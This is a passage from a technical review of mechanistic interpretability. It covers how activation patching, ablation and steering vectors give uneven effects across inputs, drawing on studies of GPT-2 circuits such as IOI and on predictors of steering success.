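Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small image-recognition networks. For each image in a set, they defined a region containing every slightly altered version of it, then used verification software to prove that the circuit's output stayed within a fixed tolerance of the network's throughout the region. When they chose circuits by testing sample inputs, 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits met this standard, depending on the dataset. The circuits chosen using the verification software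 all met it and were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second.

They also addressed odd corrupted inputs by certifying circuits against a range of replacement activations. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits they found with zero or mean ablation passed. The software can't yet handle the largest language models, and a proof about slightly altered images doesn't cover very different ones.

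Researchers can also replace the maximum with a high percentile. However many input pairs they sample, a worse one may exist, but they can put a limit on how common worse pairs are. With 59 random pairs, the chance that all fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 5%. Researchers can therefore be 95% confident that at most 5% of all pairs are worse than the worst one they saw. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 pairs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a more general formula that doesn't rely on the single worst result.

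This replaces a claim about every input with a claim about a population, as the first view does, but the claim is about the population's tail instead of its mean. It also separates the three circuits. If we again assume that the network is certain of its answer, then at the 99th percentile of the matched pairs the Greater-Than circuit would give that answer a probability of about 72%, the IOI circuit 8% and the docstring circuit 1%.

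## Fourth view: the intervention itself behaves differently on different inputs

When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the IOI circuit, its behavior came much closer to the full network's once the corrupted prompts matched the clean ones, although the circuit was the same. On the fourth view, uneven results often come from the intervention in this way. If so, a failed patch is no reason to propose a second mechanism or reject the first.

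### What noising and denoising measure

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that a component can have two quite different effects on the same pair of prompts. Write a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted one, and M(a) for the component's activation on the clean prompt. Y(a′, M(a)) is then the output when the network reads the corrupted prompt but the component has its clean activation. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

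PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Noising measures the natural indirect effect:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Both compare the component's clean activation with its corrupted one. The difference lies in the rest of the network, which processes the corrupted prompt in denoising and the clean prompt in noising. In a transformer, the residual stream always carries information around the component, and later layers combine that information with the component's output. The interaction effect is the amount by which the component's effect changes between the two settings:

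INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

So NIE = PIE + INT. If INT is positive, the component has a larger effect when the rest of the network processes the clean prompt. If INT is zero, noising and denoising give the same result.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these quantities for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Head 9 of layer 9 (L9H9) is a name mover, one of the heads that copy the right name to the output. The last column of the table shows the measured average effects. The logit differences are calculated from assumed starting values of 3.56 for the clean run and 0 for the corrupted one.

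| Prompt the network reads | L9H9 has its clean activation | L9H9 has its corrupted activation | Effect of L9H9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 2.575 | 0 | +2.575 (PIE) |
| Clean | 3.560 | 3.266 | +0.294 (NIE) |

The interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, almost as large in magnitude as the pure effect. L9H9 ranks first of the 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. Another name mover, L9H6, drops from second to 142nd because its effect changes sign, from +1.085 to −0.473.

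The direction of patching also changes how uneven a head's effects look. The published confidence intervals imply that L9H9's effect has a standard deviation across prompt pairs of about 1.18 under denoising and 0.60 under noising. If the effects were normally distributed, about 1% of them would be negative under denoising and about 31% under noising. A researcher who used only noising might look for something unusual about the prompts with negative effects, even though the head contributes positively to nearly all prompts under denoising. But denoising doesn't always give more even results. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

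### Why the interaction grows with distance

Suppose a component sends a signal m, the rest of the network sends a signal b, and later layers multiply them. If both signals are 1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one, the outputs of the four runs are 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. If both signals are instead 3 on the clean prompt, the interaction is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4, so doubling the change in each signal quadruples the interaction.

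Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this rule:

INT = (change in the component) × (average curvature) × (change in the rest of the network)

Curvature here means how strongly the effect of one change depends on the other. If later layers simply add the two signals, the curvature is zero and so is the interaction, however different the prompts are. For six heads in GPT-2 small, the interaction grew roughly linearly as the patched activation was moved gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The formula predicts this when only one of the two changes grows.

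They also compared how noising and denoising rank the heads. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | the two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
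| IOI | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the best evidence that the choice of corrupted prompt matters, because the task and model are the same in both. The other rows also differ in task or model.

If the two prompts are farther apart in some pairs than in others in a dataset, noising could have uneven effects even when the network processes every prompt in the same way. Researchers can check this by testing whether the pairs with the largest changes in activation also have the largest interactions. They are unlikely to notice the problem in networks compiled from known programs, which several benchmarks use. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was zero for every component and every pair of inputs.

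### Backup heads and self-repair

Components also interact when researchers ablate several at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using activations from the corrupted prompts, and the logit difference fell by 3.68. When they ablated only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, it fell by 4.75. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, ablating every head reduced the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

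Self-repair occurs when later components make up for part of what an ablation removed. The best-known case is the IOI circuit's backup heads, which seem to take over from the name movers. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers and remeasured the other heads. Three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers barely changed. The largest changes came from heads that normally favour the wrong name. L10H7 went from lowering the logit difference by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27, and L11H2 went from lowering it by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Much of the apparent backup therefore comes from heads that normally counteract the name movers and stop doing so when the name movers' output is removed.

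Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They then weakened the signal in those core neurons step by step until it reached the value for the opposite verdict, and measured how much other units contributed at each step. A backup that switches on in an emergency would do nothing at first and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 units they tested followed a sloping straight line:

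contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the core signal

The slope was negative for 52 of the 68 units. These units, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, oppose the core neurons in ordinary runs and oppose them less as the core signal weakens. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The ratio of 52 to 16 doesn't describe whole networks, because the team selected units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

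*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found a gradual response. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from the model Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew and the heads that suppress copying did so less and less, until they had almost stopped. But cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to certain backup heads didn't produce the backup response, so a rule about a unit's direct input doesn't fully explain it.

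Opposition between components is common in larger models even without an intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote, and reverses more of it when the previous layer writes more strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B this happened about 12.4 times per newline token and 7.6 times per occurrence of "sustainability". If the next layer also corrects a patched activation, the same patch could survive on one token and mostly disappear on another. The pattern is absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI results.

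### One ablation, many doses

If a network's response depends on how much of a signal an ablation removes, researchers need to know that amount for each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues measure it as a dose. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

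λ = 2 × (midpoint − v) / (partner's value − normal value)

Zero ablation sets v to 0, which may be nowhere near either prompt's value. Here are three invented cases.

| Normal value | Partner's value | Dose from zero ablation | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | −0.33 | removes it and slightly reverses it |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | reverses it three times over |
| 2 | 4 | +3 | makes it three times as strong |

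The last two rows are a pair of prompts. Setting the neuron to zero moves its activation on one prompt far past its original value on the partner prompt, and moves its activation on the partner even further from the first prompt's original value. If the neuron supports the right answer on both prompts, this ablation will tend to hurt performance on one and help on the other, so the effect would appear to reverse even though the neuron plays the same role in both.

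Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for each pair, because when a pair's two values are close, a small error produces a large dose. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which input supplies the replacement. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task, and the linear relationship they found between dose and response holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Many zero-ablation doses fall outside that range, where responses level off.

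Miller and colleagues identify six choices in testing a circuit, including the replacement value. The others are how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which token positions to include, whether to destroy or restore the clean signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

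These choices can change what a circuit has to do to pass a test. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a head affects every later component that reads its output, whereas ablating a connection affects only one. Researchers can also test whether a circuit is enough to do the task by restoring clean activations inside it or corrupting those outside it, but restored activations can also pass information through connections that aren't in the circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that published scores depend on the researchers' methods and choice of metric as well as on the circuits. A circuit may therefore score low on some prompts because the method tests it on a task the researchers didn't intend.

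### States that the network never produces

An intervention can also combine activations that never occur together. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the horizontal position from one state and the vertical position from another can give a point 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods on language models and found that all produced states outside the natural range.

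This is harmless for many claims if the difference doesn't affect later layers. To show how it can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A if the activations of three units add up to more than zero. They added the average difference between the two classes to each class B input. Researchers often make steering vectors the same way.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Class |
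|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, with vector added | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, with vector added | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

An intervention can succeed on every input and still work in different ways. The vector changes the answer on both class B inputs, so a researcher who counted successes would report 100%. But on the first input it works through unit 3, which no natural input activates, and on the second it works through unit 1, which class A inputs also use.

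The hidden unit can also cause failures later. Grant and colleagues added a signal from the surrounding context and a third possible answer, C. In the first case, the altered input still produced A when the context signal was below 0.75, but it produced C when the signal was between 0.75 and 1, although natural inputs never produce C in that range. A researcher who tried both contexts would find that the patch works on some inputs but not others, and the patch alone would cause the inconsistency.

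Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states and checking whether the effect survives. In the first case it disappears, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural state. But it also disappears in the second case, where it relied on an ordinary unit. Both altered states move to the point halfway between the two class A inputs, where the network's total is zero. The test can therefore reject a patch that works through a normal route. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from natural states from harmless ones.

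### Patching part of a state

Researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activations, hoping to isolate one piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can create a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three hidden units:

- Unit 1 copies the input, but the output ignores it.
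- Unit 2 is always 0, but the output would count it double.
- Unit 3 copies the input and passes it on.

An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second input into the first along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Unit 3 still holds 1, even though the output is what it would be if the patch had replaced the stored number. The patch used the variation in unit 1, which has no effect on the output, to activate unit 2, which is normally dormant.

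Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes the order of the two names in an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt. They searched first in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that plays no significant part in the published circuit, and then in the residual stream. A 100% reduction in the logit difference would make the two names' logits equal.

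| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect once the researchers remove the part that can't influence the output, as in the toy network. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect after the same removal, and they regard it as genuine.

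In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test also rejects directions that everybody accepts. Unit 3 of the toy network clearly carries the number, but if researchers split its direction in the same way and remove the disconnected part, the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider a patch that changes 4.2% of answers to be a failure to find anything, not an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting changed answers is too crude, because several components may contribute to an answer and each may shift the model's preference without changing the answer. The same patch therefore looks like a substantial partial success when researchers measure the shift in preference, and a failure when they count changed answers.

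Wu and colleagues are right about unit 3, so removing the disconnected part can't be a decisive test. But their objection doesn't apply to comparing the learned direction with its whole layer. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly favoured the right name, so the direction had an effect that the layer did not. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use this comparison as their standard. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole state. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction.

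Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in which such a patch produces uneven results. In a film-review task, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to complete a sentence with a positive or negative word. At the verb in layer 10, patching the whole state had 10% of the effect of switching the entire review, while patching only a learned direction had 86% on average. Nearly all of the learned direction's effect came from pairs in which the patch came from a negative review. In the reverse pairs, the same direction moved the answer by only 3%. The patch raised the model's attention to the verb in one case and lowered it in the other. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention fixed, the effect fell to about that of patching the whole state.

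The usual training objective rewards a direction for having a larger effect, whether or not the network normally uses it. Training directions to match the effect of patching the whole state removed most of the excess. Across six models, the usual objective found a direction with an effect at 4,300 of the 4,630 places where patching the whole state had no detectable effect. One defense of learned directions is that the whole state may contain two real signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but find it implausible as a general explanation, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

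### Patching two components together

Circuit explanations often assume that a head's measured effect will still hold when something else in the circuit changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally can't test this assumption. Suppose head A feeds head B. If researchers patch A, B recomputes its output from the new signal, and if they patch B, A keeps its clean value, so they never see A changed while B is held at a value they chose.

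If B's output b depends on A's output a in a straight line, b = ma + c, and a₀ is A's clean value, then the term

(a − a₀) × (b − ma − c)

is zero in every one of these runs. Patching A makes the second factor zero, and patching B makes the first factor zero. An explanation that includes this term and one that leaves it out will therefore fit the data equally well, but they make different predictions when both heads change. A general cubic formula in two variables has 10 coefficients, and patching one head at a time can pin down only 7 combinations of them, which leaves 30.0% of the possibilities undetermined. With five heads there are 56 coefficients and 16 combinations, so the share rises to 71.4%. These figures assume straight-line connections. With the normalisation formulas that Kadu and colleagues analysed, only terms of degree 5 or higher can hide, and with a softmax, the function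 that turns scores into attention weights, none can.

In 185 runs on three language models, patching a single component could always detect a difference of this kind in principle, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the interaction was more than ten times as large when both components were patched as when only one was.

They then measured one interaction directly in the IOI circuit. They changed the output of an S-inhibition head, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name, and checked whether this changed the effect of a name mover's output on the answer. The calculation uses the same four-run pattern as INT. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction in all eight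 sentence templates. A comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too small to separate from rounding error.

The 2.62% change doesn't conflict with L9H9's interaction of −2.281, because the experiments varied different things. Kadu and colleagues changed one other head, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the prompt for the whole rest of the network. Kadu and colleagues also fixed the name mover's output, which blocks the main way an S-inhibition head is thought to influence it. Their result means that the two heads' outputs, once produced, combine almost additively. A model fitted to single patches couldn't have established this, because its typical error in predicting the interaction was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction.

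### When dependence on context is the mechanism

A critic of the fourth view can object that a component's dependence on context may be what researchers are looking for. Dismissing interaction as an artefact would mean dismissing the S-inhibition head L8H6, which has the largest noising effect of any head in the network. Its PIE is −0.021 and its NIE is +1.214, so almost all of its effect is interaction. Denoising shows almost no effect because the head's signal about which name to avoid is useless when the rest of the network is processing three unrelated names.

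Choosing more similar prompts would not solve this problem. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the interactions almost disappear, but the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, also drop out of the top 26 under noising. One of these heads ranks second when the corrupted prompts have three unrelated names instead.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues agree with the critic on this point. They call interaction a diagnostic rather than a nuisance, and compare it to findings in epidemiology, such as a study in which drinking alcohol was associated with a higher risk of a stomach infection in younger people and a lower risk in older ones. In the IOI circuit, name movers mostly have negative interactions, and S-inhibition and induction heads have positive ones, so the sign is some evidence of a head's role. But the sign doesn't identify the head's partners,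 because three of the backup heads have negative interactions but don't respond when researchers ablate the name movers.

Researchers can test whether an uneven result comes from the intervention or from the network. If an ablation helps on some prompts and hurts on others, for example, they can repeat it at the same dose on every prompt, or with many different donors. If the difference disappears, it came from the ablation. In 105 of 185 runs by Kadu and colleagues, patching two components at first seemed worse than patching one at detecting some interaction. But the single patches had pushed activations further, beyond the donor's own values. When Kadu and colleagues used the same range for both methods, the number of such runs fell to 9.

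Researchers can also move an activation gradually towards its replacement. An effect that appears only outside the range of natural values is probably an artifact of the intervention, whereas one that grows steadily within that range is more likely to be real. To check a learned direction, they can patch the whole state at the same place and see whether this has a similar effect on the same inputs.

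If the difference survives, the best evidence that it belongs to the mechanism is another component that accounts for it. According to the published account of IOI, S-inhibition heads influence other heads that copy or suppress names, so ablating an S-inhibition head should change what those other heads do. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated L8H6, the harm done by L10H7 fell from 1.25 logits to 0.62. But the circuit's 26 heads form 325 pairs and 2,600 groups of three, so in larger networks researchers will need a good guess about which components interact before they can run this test.

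## Can success be predicted from the input? Evidence from steering

Researchers can also test an explanation of uneven effects by using it to predict what an intervention will do on new inputs. If some property of an input predicts whether the intervention will work, the variation is systematic, and an account of the mechanism should explain it. If nothing predicts it, the variation may be noise or have a cause that nobody has measured. Most of the evidence comes from steering vectors, which have been tested on hundreds of behaviours and concepts.

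When the output measure is a logit difference, each effect is exact, so noise can't explain why the effect differs between two inputs. Noise does matter for generated text, because the random choice of tokens and the mistakes of any model that judges the text both affect the result.

### Steerability as a slope

Tan and colleagues used Contrastive Activation Addition, which builds each steering vector from the average difference in activations between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Their questions had two options, A and B, one of which matched the target behaviour, and they recorded the residual stream at the answer letter. On new questions, they multiplied the vector by a strength λ and added it at the same layer. They tried seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other answer at each strength, and fitted a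 straight line to the seven points. They call its slope steerability. Here are two invented questions.

| Strength λ | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −1.9 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | +1.24 |
| Question 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.47 |

The model starts with the same preference on both questions, but the vector moves it in opposite directions. Question 2 is anti-steerable. The average slope is +0.38, so the vector would seem to work moderately well if we looked only at a score for the whole dataset.

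*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model where the steered activations feed straight into the logits, steering changes the logits by the same amounts whatever the input. A vector with such a constant effect would be useless in a multiple-choice test, because the answer that matches the behaviour is A on half the questions and B on the other half. A constant push towards A would help on the first half and do equal harm on the second. To promote the behaviour on both halves, the later layers have to combine the vector with information about which letter stands for the behaviour on each question. Uneven results are therefore unsurprising, since steering in this format depends on an interaction between the vector and the input.

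### Inputs that move the wrong way

A July 2024 study by Tan and colleagues was the first to analyse this variation input by input. It covered two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and 40 datasets, most of them about a chat model's personality or attitudes. For every behaviour, steerability varied widely across inputs and was negative on some, which are called anti-steerable. In several datasets, nearly half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Datasets with high median steerability tended to have a single cluster of values, while those with a low median more often had two, one of which was sometimes negative.

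Steering effects can form two clusters without two mechanisms if the vector also favours one answer letter. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the logit difference in favour of the behaviour and 0.8 in favour of the letter A. The effect is then +1.3 when the answer matching the behaviour is A and −0.3 when it is B. If A and B are the matching answer equally often, half of the questions are anti-steerable and the effects form two clusters, although the vector promotes the behaviour equally on all of them.

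Tan and colleagues found such biases. In some datasets, a large part of the variance in steerability depended on whether the matching answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No". The favoured letter varied across datasets, while "Yes" tended to be easier to promote than "No". They had already balanced the letters in the training data, so balancing doesn't remove the bias. The usual corrections for a model's preference for one letter don't help either, because they adjust the starting logit difference and don't affect how much steering changes it.

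Researchers know the position of the matching answer before they steer, and they can use it to predict a different conditional average effect for each group of new questions. But position is part of the test's format and is unrelated to honesty, ambition or whatever else the vector is supposed to promote. In other datasets, most of the variance remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues accounted for both biases.

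They also checked whether a vector still works when the prompt changes, by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and comparing each dataset's steerability with and without them. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. (A rank correlation compares the order of two sets of values, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.) Vectors carried over somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. A larger change of setting weakens the effect more. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that the traits became significantly weaker when the vectors were moved from the prompts used to build them to summarising texts and writing emails.

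### Which behaviours can be steered

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training data. With the same Llama model and 36 datasets, they again found that about a third of all inputs were anti-steerable. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

Noise in the steering vector can't explain why some inputs are anti-steerable. Vectors from different random samples of 200 or more training examples pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) More training examples of the same kind would therefore barely change the vector, and wouldn't make those inputs steerable. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave much more varied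 vectors, with similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet on any one dataset they worked about equally well. Success seems to depend more on the behaviour being steered than on the details of how the vector is made.

Two properties of the training activations separated the good datasets from the bad ones. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the full definitions:

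- **Directional agreement** is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference for each training example. If the individual differences point in many directions, their mean describes few of them well.
- **Discriminability**, written d′, measures how far apart the two classes of activation lie along the steering direction: d′ = (mean of matching − mean of non-matching) / typical spread within a class.

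If the two class means lie at +1 and −1 and the spread within each class is 0.65, then d′ = 2 / 0.65 = 3.1. Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

Braun's thesis also includes a dataset that steered badly. The two classes overlapped along the steering direction, but a trained linear method found another direction that separated them completely. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour cleanly and that the steering vector misses it, because Braun fitted the new direction to 1,000 activations and plotted the same 1,000. This model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and with more dimensions than points, a linear rule can almost always separate any two groups, even randomly labelled ones.

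Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (length of the steering vector)² / (total variance within the two classes)

Across all combinations of dataset, layer and model, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which corresponds to about 58% of the variance. A correlation like this could arise just because some layers both separate the classes better and respond more to steering. With the average differences between layers removed, it was still 0.74. It was also 0.74 with the average differences between datasets removed, though the rank correlation fell to 0.56.

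Bhattarai and Alhanai also used a simulation to try to find out why the ratio works. They built artificial activations from one true direction plus a random mixture of others, calculated the steering vector in the usual way and compared it with the true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the two directions matched, but only −0.33 with the number of other features active at once. On this account, steering fails when the average difference between the two classes isn't the direction that carries the behaviour. But the simulation assumes that such a direction exists, and they acknowledge that a third factor might improve both separation and steering.

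Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, instead used the model's own output step, which normally turns the final activations into logits. Billa applied this step to earlier layers and scored each layer by how often the top-ranked token was already the right answer. In 24 closely matched concept families, the best layer's score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering, depending on the model. Across tasks that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. The second result applies to a user who wants to compare very different behaviours.

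However, measures of separation did not predict success in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of public figures. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that detect a concept very well but suppress it when researchers add them to the activations, so separation can't be sufficient for control. The test format may partly explain the disagreement, since the favourable correlations come from tests in which a single token decides the result.

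### Predictions for single inputs

Knowing that half of a dataset's inputs are anti-steerable doesn't identify which ones they are. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to predicting individual results, and did so for free text. They generated 1.42 million responses by combining 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three small models, two kinds of vector and up to 45 steering strengths. A language model classified each response as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the text no longer answered the prompt coherently, or successful if it was coherent and showed the concept. Fan and colleagues excluded combinations in which the model showed the concept without steering.

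The table gives the percentage of successful responses for vectors built from differences of means.

| Model | Surface form, such as emojis or capitals | Conversational move, such as a clarifying question | Persona, topic or overall framing | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 24 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 30 | 27 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 21 | 20 | 16 |

The rates are low partly because they include every steering strength, and many of those were too weak or too strong. Features that are easy to spot, such as capital letters, were harder to produce than a persona. The strengths that worked, and the width of the working range, varied more between concepts than between prompts.

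To predict the outcome of one attempt, Fan and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. Generate the first six tokens of the response with the vector in place.
2. Feed the same text through the model without the vector.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several layers and tokens. One useful feature is how closely the change between them lines up with the steering vector.
4. Give these features, together with the strength and the length of the vector, to a classifier made of many small decision trees.

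They scored the classifier by its macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's real cases that it finds. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the three classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Random guessing would score a third at best. For vectors built from differences of means, the classifier scored about 0.8 on new combinations of familiar concepts and prompts, and about 0.7 on 30 concepts that it had never seen.

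This is good evidence that the outcomes are not random, but it doesn't show that success can be predicted from the input, because the features come from a model that is already being steered. The classifier gets over 75% of the information it uses from the first two generated tokens. Similarly, a doctor may predict a patient's recovery well from a blood sample taken an hour after the first dose and still not know which patients to treat. This is why guidance on clinical trials recommends using traits recorded before treatment.

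The score also combines two tasks. As the strength rises, under-steering becomes steadily rarer and over-steering more common, so a classifier given only the strength would get many cases right. Telling a successful attempt from one that was slightly too weak is harder, and the classifier did worse at it. It correctly labelled at least 87% of over-steered responses, but it labelled between 20% and 37% of successful ones as under-steered.

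Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a much simpler check on five behaviours and three models. They had the steered model answer a question, then fed the question and answer back through the model without steering and recorded which side of the midpoint between the two training classes the answer's activation fell on. They scored the check with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance.

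On multiple-choice questions, the check scored between 0.92 and 1.00 for three behaviours: preferring immediate rewards, accepting correction and making up facts. It scored between −0.07 and 0.30 for the other two, flattery and a wish to survive. The values of d′ were between about 5 and 10 for the first three behaviours and below 2.5 for the other two. So Braun's measure for whole datasets also indicates where a check on single answers can be trusted. But in open-ended text, the scores varied widely across behaviours, models and types of vector, and no way of building the vector made the check reliable.

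The check uses even later information than Fan and colleagues' classifier, because it reads an answer that already exists. It isn't needed in multiple choice, where the researcher can look up which letter matches the behaviour. It would be useful in free text, but it failed there. The test sets were small, with 50 multiple-choice questions and 32 free-text questions. If the check agreed with the judge on 24 of 32 responses, the true agreement rate could be between about 58% and 87%, so some of the inconsistency may be sampling error.

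### Choosing a vector for each input

Even an imperfect predictor could help someone decide whether to steer. In medicine, a treatment rule assigns each patient the treatment with the best predicted outcome for similar patients. Statisticians judge the rule by comparing the average outcome if everyone follows it with the average outcome if everyone gets the same treatment.

Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit difference on two thirds of inputs and subtracts 0.5 on the rest. Steering every input gives an average gain of 0.50. A perfect rule for choosing which inputs to steer would skip the anti-steerable ones and gain 0.67. But a rule that is right 80% of the time in each group would miss 20% of the inputs that benefit and still steer 20% of the anti-steerable ones. Its average gain would be 0.53 − 0.03 = 0.50, the same as steering every input.

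Increasing the steering strength does not remove the need for a good rule to predict success from the input. According to *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts barely respond at standard strengths. A strength of 8 shifts the logit difference on almost all of them, but the generated text often becomes incoherent or goes off topic.

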